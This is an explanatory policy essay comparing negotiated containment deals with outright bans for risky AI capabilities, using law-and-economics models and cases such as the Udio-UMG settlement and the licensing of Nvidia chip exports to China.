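# Negotiated containment deals as an alternative to prohibiting risky AI capabilities

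## What a containment deal is and how it differs from a ban

A containment deal is an agreement that permits a risky AI capability while limiting who may use it, for what, or where its outputs may go. A ban forbids building, releasing or using the capability, and the parties cannot negotiate an exemption. For example, a ban on software that generates songs from typed requests would stop everyone from running it, while a deal could let a company run it as long as the songs stay on its own site. The music-generation company Udio accepted roughly that condition in October 2025, when it settled a copyright suit with Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company. Their joint announcement described a "walled garden" (Universal Music Group, 2025), meaning a service where people can make and play outputs but not take them out. Newsday reported that Udio's chief executive said downloads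 would be unavailable.

Agreements between AI companies and the owners of music, news and books have multiplied since 2023. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) puts the number of content licences at about 280 in April 2026. Not all of these are containment deals. A containment deal has a boundary, meaning terms that limit how the AI company uses the material, and this boundary makes it an alternative to a ban. A contract that hands over a newspaper archive for a fee without limiting its use is not a containment deal.

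### The parts of a deal

Besides the boundary, a deal has a threat behind it, a permission, a payment, some means of checking and an exit.

The threat matters because a company with a working product will rarely accept limits without getting something in return. In June 2024 the big record labels sued Udio and its rival Suno. According to *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (2024), published by the RIAA, the labels' trade body, they sought declarations that the services had infringed, court orders against further infringement, and damages of as much as $150,000 per work. The ABA Journal estimated that the damages could come to billions of dollars. Both companies had built their products before they had to bargain with the labels. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in Suno who would probably not have invested if the company had held licences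 from the start: "I think they needed to make this product without constraints." In other fields the threat is a refused export licence or a cancelled contract.

The permission covers what the developer may now do without fear of that threat, and the boundary is where the permission stops. Payment is a separate matter, though news coverage usually focuses on it. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over several years, but readers can't tell from that figure what OpenAI may not do with the articles.

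Deals also differ in how the parties check compliance. Universal and Udio announced technical measures, namely fingerprinting and filtering. Other deals rely on audits, logs of user requests, or only the other side's good faith. Exit terms specify what happens when the agreement lapses or someone breaks it, including whether the service closes, whether the developer must delete a model, and what each side keeps. Some exit terms are impossible to carry out for technical reasons.

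### Where a boundary can sit

Developers train an AI model by running a large body of examples, the training data, through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power has the model's capabilities.

A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Governance writers call such arrangements structured access. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or correct a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range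 of release options, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to models released with their data and code and no restrictions.

A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses, it cannot take them back. Hosting sites can remove copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this with deterring many casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy. A deal over an open-weight model therefore offers no real way to withdraw the model, and little to contain it beyond whatever the developer left out during training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which leaving material out helped. Researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data, and the resulting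 model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models with safeguards added after training. Nobody yet knows which other capabilities the method works for.

Many developers also write their boundary into terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these terms have much legal force. They argue that copyright probably does not cover model weights or outputs, so a developer may have no copyright to license. A contract might still bind the customer, but no one else. Courts had barely tested their reading of the law when Henderson and Lemley wrote. If it is right, a developer's control over a closed model comes mostly from keeping the weights where outsiders cannot copy them.

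### Three ways to protect an interest

Lawyers have an older way of classifying these arrangements. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) starts after the law has decided whose interest should prevail, for example that of a neighbour who wants silence over one who wants to make noise. The law must then choose how to protect that interest.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants the interest must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the interest if they pay a price set by a court or agency, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids the sale, even between a willing buyer and seller. The same house can fall under all three rules. Its owner may sell it freely, the government may take it for a road at an appraised price, and a sale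 the owner made while drunk is void.

Negotiated licences fall under the property rule, and so, less obviously, do the court orders that the record labels sought. An order to stop infringing gives the winner a veto that it can sell, so the labels could still have licensed Udio even if they had won everything they asked for. This is why a lawsuit can end in a deal and a ban in the strict sense cannot.

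Compulsory payment is a liability rule, and the case for it rests on the difficulty of bargaining. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land split among 1,000 owners, each of whom values their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would each pay $100 to turn the tract into a park. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town, so the sale should go through. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if they demand more than $10,000 on average, the sale fails. Setting the price by official valuation stops holdouts from blocking the sale, but it risks underpaying an owner who values their parcel at more than the official price.

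AI training poses the same problem with far more owners. In 2025, President Trump called paying for every article and book "not doable" and concluded that developers should not have to license everything. But in December 2025 an Indian government committee rejected both free use and voluntary licensing and proposed a mandatory blanket licence, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Lokmat Times reported that developers could train on anything they had lawful access to without asking permission, and would owe royalties only once they sold a product. The plan was still a proposal when the law firm Intepat described it in *AI Training and Copyright in India*, and Nasscom, the software industry's association, dissented from within the committee.

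Under a compulsory licence, an owner cannot refuse to license its work, so it cannot set conditions such as containment. Had Universal been under such a scheme, it would have collected royalties from Udio but would have had no veto to trade for a walled garden. A legislature could write a boundary into the scheme, but the parties would not have negotiated it.

Bans are inalienability rules, and one argument for them is that they prevent harm to third parties, the people who have no part in the negotiation. Suppose a landowner wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would pay him not to, but there are too many of them to organise, and each hopes the others will pay. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the damage. But if the damage is so large that no buyer would pay the tax, Calabresi and Melamed think it would be wasteful to set up a system for calculating it, and the state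 should simply bar the sale. They say much the same of harms that nobody can price in an acceptable way.

Music is an easy case on this test because the labels that complained of harm also held the rights and could bargain over them. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, anyone could be a victim, and the potential victims own nothing that the developer needs to buy. Someone else, usually a government, has to bargain for them, and it may have other interests. For years, American officials refused to trade away export controls on sensitive technology for money. Then the administration offered to let Nvidia sell restricted chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald described this change in *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks*.

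*Optional Law in Property* notes that many later articles reject Calabresi and Melamed's view that property rules are the more efficient choice when transaction costs are low. Their classification of the rules is useful whether or not they were right about which one to choose.

### A ban on paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, produced the fullest recent design for an AI ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The treaty targets superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

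The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. The cap would forbid training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So that compliance with the cap can be checked, the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-grade Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

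A cap on computing alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years, the same capability would need 243 (3⁵) times less computing, so a training run just under the cap could do what had once taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They would therefore also ban some AI research, a step they call "normally a bad idea".

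Scher and colleagues write that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". They make an exception for superintelligence because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such a system pursue human ends, and because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction too high. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, everyone alive is a third party and no payment could cover the loss. Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police every use of it as well as the training of new ones. A containment deal usually starts after the capability has been built.

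The strength of this argument depends on how likely an extremely bad outcome is. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Most put the chance lower. The argument also does not apply to song generators, or to misuse that a society could recover from. In those cases, a boundary that stops most of the harm may well be worth more than a ban that also stops the benefit.

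Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would have serious downsides, including lost benefits, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, and leaks of secrets through inspection. They also acknowledge that the political will is missing, and that an American pause without China might gain only about six months. In the 2026 conference version, they cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. States would negotiate the treaty, but it counts as a ban because no developer could pay for an exemption.

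### Four questions to ask of a deal

A signed agreement may change what people can do with a capability, or only who gets the money. Four questions help to tell which.

1. What became impossible, or costlier? A clause on paper may do neither. The usual licences for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, contain terms that would rule out making sexual images of people without their consent. People made them anyway. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley found, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction to enforce terms of this kind; the San Francisco City Attorney, who was party to no such licence, sued some of the websites involved. Removing a download button at least puts work in the user's way.

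2. Did the use fall, or did it move? Leakage is restricted use that carries on through substitutes, resale or breach. For language models the obvious substitute is an open-weight one. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that these trailed the best closed models by less than a year, and by August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the gap at "only several months". A boundary around one company's model may buy no more time than that, unless the makers of the substitutes accept a boundary too.

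3. Who would notice a breach? A record label can look for stray songs on streaming services and has a financial reason to do it. When somebody asks a closed model about pathogens, often only the developer is in a position to see. Terms of use also stop at the first customer. If that customer posts the model's output online and a stranger picks it up, the stranger never agreed to anything.

4. Who was paid, and for what? Some of the money in a deal may be rent, meaning income above what it takes to call forth a product or service, which someone gains by controlling access to something scarce. Rent does not prove that a boundary is a sham, and a ban creates winners of its own. Calabresi and Melamed observe that forbidding the sale of babies makes poorer those who could cheaply produce them and richer those who get a baby free by some other route. They advise suspicion whenever someone defends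 a prohibition on high-minded grounds. A ban on song generators would have protected musicians from a flood of machine-made imitations, and would probably also have raised the value of every back catalogue that Universal owns.

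## When a deal does better than a ban: a simple model

How much of the harm must a boundary stop before a deal is worth more than a ban? The answer depends on what the capability is good for, how much damage it could do, and how well the ban itself would work. A short calculation puts these together. Its terms are:

- B, the benefit of the permitted uses
- H, the expected harm of unrestricted use, meaning the size of the damage times its probability (a 1% chance of losing 30,000 counts as 300)
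- K, the cost of running the boundary, including filters, audits and staff to review requests
- E, the cost of enforcing a ban
- c, the containment rate, meaning the share of H that the boundary prevents
- b, the share of H that a ban prevents

B, H, K and E are yearly amounts in the same currency. Zero stands for a world in which nobody has the capability.

Open release brings the full benefit B and the full harm H, so it is worth B − H. A deal keeps the benefit, costs K to run, and lets through the share of harm that the boundary misses, 1 − c, so it is worth B − K − (1 − c)H. A ban gives up the benefit, costs E to enforce, and still lets through a share of the harm, 1 − b, because some people will break it. It is worth −(1 − b)H − E.

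Suppose B = 100, H = 300, K = 10, b = 0.95 and E = 5. These numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

| Option | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | B − H | −200 |
| Ban | −(1 − b)H − E | −20 |
| Deal with c = 0.9 | B − K − (1 − c)H | 60 |
| Deal with c = 0.5 | B − K − (1 − c)H | −60 |

A deal that stops 90% of the harm is easily the best option here, while one that stops half of it is worse than the ban. To find the break-even point, set the deal's value equal to the ban's and solve for c:

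c = b − (B − K + E) / H

This comes to 0.95 − 95/300, or about 0.63. Between 0.63 and 0.70, the deal does better than the ban but still has negative value, so people would on the whole be better off if nobody had built the capability.

The break-even containment rate rises with H. If H were 3,000 and everything else stayed the same, the rate would be about 0.92. As H grows, the rate approaches b, so a boundary around a catastrophic capability has to be almost as effective as a ban. The formulas also use the same B for open release and for the deal, although a boundary usually blocks some harmless uses. Udio's customers, for example, can't take even harmless songs elsewhere. If the boundary removed a fifth of the benefit, with H at its original value, the deal would need a containment rate of 0.70 to match the ban.

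The payment, P, appears in none of the formulas because the developer's loss of P cancels the other party's gain. If the boundary is the same, deals with payments of 5 and 50 have the same total value. P still matters for fairness, since it may compensate someone for a real loss. If the payment leads musicians to record songs they would not otherwise have made, the value of those songs belongs in B, and any part of the payment that produces nothing new is rent.

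### Who bears the harm

The parties to a deal choose c to suit themselves. This works well if they include the people who would suffer the harm. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) explains why with the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three steers destroy 6 tons, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without the third steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns him at least $3 more than his other costs, so the herd ends up the same size.

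This result requires that bargaining cost nothing. In the careful modern version given by Medema (2020), if people are rational and transactions are free, resources go to their most efficient use however the law first assigns the rights. Further conditions must hold for them to go to the *same* use under every assignment. One is that lack of money doesn't stop people from expressing how much they value something, as it might for a poor farmer who doesn't have the $3.

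Suppose the parties are a record label and the developer of a music generator instead of the farmer and the cattle-raiser. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 would cost the developer another 20 in filters and lost sales, but it would prevent 120 of harm (0.4 × 300). If the label would bear all of that harm, it could cut its licence fee by between 20 and 120 in exchange for the tighter boundary, and both sides would gain. They would probably agree to this without a regulator.

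The outcome changes if the label bears only a tenth of the harm and people outside the negotiation bear the rest. The tighter boundary still costs 20 but now saves the label only 12, so the parties choose the loose one. Together they are 75 better off than with no product, but outsiders suffer harm of 135, so the total is −60, as in the table. With these numbers, the parties would choose the tighter boundary only if they bore more than a sixth of the harm.

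The loose boundary also allows a larger payment, because it leaves the developer with 90 to share after running costs, compared with 70 under the tight one. A label with a veto could therefore charge up to 90 for the weaker protection. This can happen even when both parties are honest and careful, because each gives up something valuable for something it wants more.

In principle the outsiders could pay for a tighter boundary themselves, since it would save them 108, far more than it costs. But Coase notes that such a transaction requires finding the people to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and inspecting to make sure that everyone keeps to it. He thought the costs of doing this for smoke that drifts over a whole town might be so high that government regulation would do better. The costs would be higher still for the potential victims of an AI-designed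 pathogen. Calabresi and Melamed's case for barring some sales is based on this difficulty in making deals.

A government that bargains for the outsiders will get them a better boundary if it cares about c. Coase was wary of assuming it would. He described regulators as fallible, open to political pressure and not subject to competition, and he noted that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest. In the model, a government that mainly wants revenue behaves like the label with a veto.

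### Developers that could not pay for the damage

Outsiders can also influence the developer without joining the negotiation, by suing after they are harmed. If the developer expects to pay for all the damage it causes, it will count the outsiders' losses as its own and choose the tighter boundary.

For large harms this often fails, because no one can collect more than the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who treats an accident that would leave them liable for $100,000 exactly as if the liability were $30,000. An electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, since it can lose only the $100 million. Such companies take up dangerous activities too often, and they take too little care once they have started.

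Suppose that H = 300 in the earlier example represents a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs 30,000, and that the boundary works by making the disaster less likely. A developer with assets of 3,000 can pay only a tenth of the damage. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 would then reduce its expected damages by 12 but cost it 20, so it would keep the loose boundary, as it did when nine-tenths of the harm fell on outsiders who could not sue.

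That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive to be careful, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. If proper care means the tighter boundary, a developer with assets of 4,500 would save 18 by adopting it under strict liability and 22.5 under negligence, so the boundary would be worth its cost of 20 only under negligence. But because careful companies don't pay for the accidents that still happen under a negligence rule, too many of them may enter the business.

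*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, which seems to be about the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it. Smaller AI start-ups plausibly could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These judgements rest on company finances from mid-2025, which are already old for this industry. Damage could also exceed $20 billion, so a company that could easily pay that much might still be unable to pay for a pandemic. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes. Existing insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

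Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can see how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, it may make things worse. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no precautions if its insurer cannot observe them, whereas an uninsured one has some reason to take care because it could lose its own assets. He also considered requiring a minimum level of assets, which would shut out some firms that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Direct safety rules avoid both problems, but a regulator has to know which precautions to require. A government that writes a boundary into a deal needs much the same knowledge.

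### Fees and limits on use

One objection to leaving P out of the model is that a large enough payment might reduce harmful use even without a boundary, because people usually buy less of something when its price rises.

Whether a payment reduces the risky activity depends on how the parties calculate it. Coase's cattle-raiser keeps fewer animals if each extra one costs him $3. But Coase also describes a bargain in which the cattle-raiser pays the farmer to leave a strip of land uncultivated. Since that payment does not vary with the size of the herd, it only moves income from one man to the other. A fixed licence fee for an AI model works the same way, because once the developer has paid it, another million requests add nothing to the fee. The exception is a fee so high that the developer gives up. In the example, a payment above 90 would close the service, and smaller firms would drop out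 well before that.

A payment that rises with use can change behaviour, in which case part of the payment scheme acts as a boundary and contributes to c. This works only if the fee reaches the person who decides whether to use the model, and if the harmful users are the ones who leave when the price goes up. A developer may owe a royalty on every song, but a customer with an unlimited subscription pays nothing extra for each one. A few cents a song might deter someone who uploads songs by the hundred thousand to collect tiny royalties. A similarly small fee would not deter someone trying to build a weapon, and it might drive away students before criminals.

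Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss taxes rather than private licences, but the same reasoning applies. They point out that a tax on unusually high profits takes money from the companies that gain most from large models, but doesn't make any particular harmful act more expensive, because it falls on good and bad uses alike. A tax on each token (the small unit of text in which developers often measure use) does put a price on use, but companies can avoid it by running their own models. Faivre and Cen would not price some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because they worry that companies would treat the charge as an ordinary business cost that buys them the right to continue.

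Even a well-aimed fee has a weakness when the regulator is unsure how people will respond. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when it is better to set a price for an activity and when to limit its amount. With perfect information, both give the same result. But if an activity turns out to be worth more to companies than the regulator thought, they will do more of it under a fee than the regulator intended, while a limit will hold the amount fixed and prevent some valuable uses.

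Which mistake is worse depends on two slopes. Let v be the rate at which the value of one more use falls as use increases, and h the rate at which the harm from one more use rises. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the value of another use. Put in terms of harm (Weitzman's own example was clean air), the expected advantage of a fee over a limit is roughly

σ²(v − h) / 2v²

The limit is therefore better whenever h is larger than v, that is, when harm climbs steeply enough. Weitzman gives the example of a river that is just clean enough for swimming, where a little more pollution does a lot of damage. The formula leaves out uncertainty about the harm, which affects both methods equally unless high harm tends to coincide with high or low value.

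For greenhouse gases, by contrast, Newell and Pizer estimated in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. The harm from emissions depends on the accumulated stock, and the damage from each further addition rises slowly compared with the cost of cutting back. Machine-made songs may be similar. Adding one more to a site with millions of them probably does about as much harm as adding the one before, so a fee per song could work as well as a limit. Instructions for making a pathogen are more like the river. A few fragments may be harmless, but the piece that completes the set could be disastrous, so a limit is much safer than a fee.

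This is a reason to set a boundary as well as a payment, but it doesn't settle the choice between a deal and a ban, because Weitzman compared a price with a target quantity, and that target need not be zero.

### The cost of competing for a licence

P cancels out of the totals only if nobody uses up resources trying to get it. Companies will spend money to win permission to do something that others may not do. They hire lobbyists, bring lawsuits to improve their bargaining position, and recruit former officials. The winner may recover its costs, but this work produces nothing for anyone else. Econlib, an economics reference site, calls such spending "a pure loss to the economy as a whole".

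Krueger studied this in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), using import licences. Some governments gave out licences in proportion to the size of each company's factory, so companies had a reason to build extra capacity even while existing machines stood idle, though the total number of licences might not rise. In Krueger's model, people keep joining the competition for rents until it pays no better than other work, and by then the value of the wasted effort roughly equals the value of the rents. She estimated rents from government controls in India at 7.3% of national income in 1964, and rents from Turkish import licences at about 15% of gross national product in 1968. Both estimates are rough, and they measure waste only to the extent that people competed for the rents.

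The cost of this contest must be subtracted from the value of an AI deal. With c = 0.9, the deal in the example is worth 80 more than the ban, so only a very expensive contest could cancel its advantage. With c = 0.7, the margin is 20, and moderate lobbying would be enough. Krueger noted that a complete prohibition on an import might be better than a quota because it frees the people who were fighting over licences to do something else.

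Her model also suggests that giving one importer a monopoly would usually waste less than letting many compete, though it might distribute income badly. An exclusive licence for one AI company could have the same effect, provided that companies didn't waste just as much competing for the licence. Bans attract lobbying too, because companies will spend money to have them lifted and their rivals may spend money to keep them.

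### Harm that cannot be undone

The calculations so far treat c as known, but the parties sign the deal before anyone has seen the boundary under attack. The value of c may also fall over time as competitors catch up.

Suppose that c is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. A year of the deal is then worth either 60 or −120, which averages −30, so the ban looks slightly better at −20. But a one-year trial of the deal might reveal which value of c is correct. If it does, the government can switch to the ban when c is 0.3. The second year would then be worth 60 or −20, an average of 20, and the two years together would average −10, compared with −40 for two years of the ban. Trying the deal is therefore worthwhile, even though its first year is worth less on average than a year of the ban.

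Now suppose the switch comes too late, because someone has published the model's weights or because instructions for a pathogen are already circulating. A weak boundary then causes a loss of 120 in the second year as well, and the two-year average drops to −60. The ban is now the better choice, only because the mistake has become permanent.

A trial may not reveal much about rare disasters. If unrestricted use carries a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of a year without one is 99.9% with the good boundary and 99.3% with the bad one. After such a year, a government would have learned almost nothing about which boundary it had. It would have to rely on tests, reports of attempted misuse and other indirect evidence, much of which the developer controls.

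So the case for a ban is strongest when a large harm can't be reversed and nobody can measure c in advance. A high H requires a boundary almost as tight as the ban, and in these conditions no one can show that the boundary is tight enough. Weitzman thought that planners would often prefer limits on quantity for a related reason, that they are "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes". The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted applies this reasoning in its most extreme form.

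### Bans that leak

The example assumes the ban stops 95% of the harm, which may be too generous. A country can forbid companies to offer a capability, but its residents might still download an open-weight model or use a foreign service. Krueger lists smuggling and black markets among the responses to trade restrictions, and model files are easier to smuggle than cattle. If the ban stopped only 60% of the harm, it would be worth −125. The deal would then need a containment rate of just 0.28 to beat it, and even the version that stops half the harm would be much better than the ban.

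Leakage weakens deals as well as bans. Someone who can download an unrestricted model can avoid the boundary as easily as the ban, so a fair comparison lowers c as well as b. The choice depends on the gap between them. In the example, the deal is better as long as b exceeds c by less than about 0.32. If substitutes reduce both by the same amount, the choice stays the same. Substitutes favor the deal only if they reduce b more than c, which could happen if a legal service keeps ordinary customers from looking for an illegal one. The developer can also monitor its own service for misuse, while a ban may push the same users to places where nobody is watching.

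By this accounting, even a ban that works perfectly can never be worth more than zero, because it gives up B. Coase argued that preventing harm to one person usually means harming another, and that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm". The people harmed by a ban may be as scattered as the victims of misuse. A patient who would have recovered with a drug designed using a banned model will never know it, and has no part in the negotiation either.

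## Paying for permission: chip exports to China and paid image generation on X

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it offered similar terms for a much more powerful chip, this time for 25%. A month later X, facing an outcry over sexualised images of real people, restricted part of its image generator to paying subscribers. Payment alone doesn't prevent harm, so whether these arrangements contain the risk depends on the limits that came with them.

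### The 15% share

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, stayed on sale there until April 9, 2025, when officials told the company that it would need a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's best chips but still useful. In a July 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in the fast memory that matters for running a trained model. The committee also said H20s had directly enabled DeepSeek's R1 model.

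President Trump then agreed to license the chip and said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something". *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) treats this remark as evidence that the payment had nothing to do with security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that might spread to other industries, according to Fortune (2025), and argued that these particular chips raised no security concerns. If he was right, the government had no security reason to withhold the licences, and if he was wrong, taking 15% of the revenue did nothing to reduce the danger.

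No public rule set out the payment or tied a security condition to it. Capital Brief quotes a Nvidia filing from that August which described the 15% as an "expectation" officials had expressed. Nvidia had its licences by then but had shipped nothing under them. AMD later reported about $390 million in Chinese sales of its MI308 chip for the last quarter of 2025, and its chief executive said the orders were placed earlier that year and had been waiting for a licence, according to Sun (2026).

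### The 25% terms

The H200 was a bigger concession. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, describes it as six times more powerful than the other American chips allowed for sale in China. Until January 2026, officials reviewed H200 applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective bar. The government could still grant licences, so this was not strictly a ban, and in December it named a price for them.

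This time the government did publish security conditions. They appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters that certify, among other things, that:

- the total computing power of the chips sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received of the same product, and no American order is delayed
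- no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has given the government a list of those in China, Russia and six other places who will rent the chips remotely
- a buyer that rents out computing will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undeclared users without permission
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than declared.

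Trump imposed the 25% separately from the rule, as a tariff on imported chips that exempts data centres, research and nearly every other domestic use. The tariff applies to H200s bound for China because a Taiwanese company makes them and they must first enter the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the government requires this testing so that it can collect the tariff.

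A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but the government has to rely largely on what the buyer tells the exporter about who will be using the chip a year later. The bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

The licensing figures suggest that officials did not approve requests automatically. By May 11, 2026, they had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD out of more than 3.4 million requested, or about a quarter, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has linked all three companies to the Chinese military, though it named Alibaba only in June, after that count. The export rule defines military users separately, so the Pentagon's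 view does not automatically stop a sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. The bureau says its rule adds significant security requirements.

Few of the approved chips reached China quickly. An enforcement official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had sold none, and in July Kessler called exports so far "minimal". By August the obstacle was Beijing's case-by-case licensing of imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

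Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company gave no reason for the halt and that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The American licences remain valid, and on November 20 Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. So far, Beijing's import policy seems to have kept more H200s out of mainland data centres than the American conditions have.

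Chinese companies could also get around the licence terms. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), a report on a January hearing, describes a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Renting chips was simpler and often legal. Dong notes that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained models on Oracle's cloud computers in the United States. For most of 2026, the government asked who might remotely use an H200 in China, while Chinese companies could rent American chips elsewhere. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is too recent to know how well it works.

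### The case for selling

Officials defend the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. They argue that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, and that the revenue will pay for American research instead of Huawei's. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". White House officials also reportedly believed that Huawei was catching up, citing a Huawei system that they judged to perform as well as a similar one built from Nvidia's best chips. If Huawei could supply an equivalent, refusing to sell the H200 would protect very little.

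The House Select Committee disputed this in a December 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, arguing that Huawei got such results by linking increasing numbers of its less capable chips. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported.

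The H200 can make Chinese developers dependent on American chips only if it is clearly better than Huawei's chips, and the better it is, the more it helps them train powerful models. The tariff also makes the H200 less competitive, because any part of it that Nvidia passes on to customers raises the price. Most importantly, the plan requires Beijing to accept this dependence, and Beijing has restricted imports precisely to avoid it. Chinese internet companies evidently wanted the chips, so the plan might have worked if the decision had been up to them.

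### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. Members of Congress raised both objections to the 15% share in a September 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025).

The government could argue that H20s went from Taiwan to China and so were never American exports. That argument is weaker for H200s, which pass through an American laboratory on the way. But the government could then argue that the 25% is a tax on imports, since a chip made in the United States and sold to China would be exempt. Dong replies that the exemptions leave almost nothing to tax except chips bound for China, which enter the United States only because the government requires it. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome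 uncertain. It found no court decision on the ban on licence fees. It also says the government probably couldn't defend the charge as payment for a service, since the amount depends on the value of the chips and not on the cost of reviewing them.

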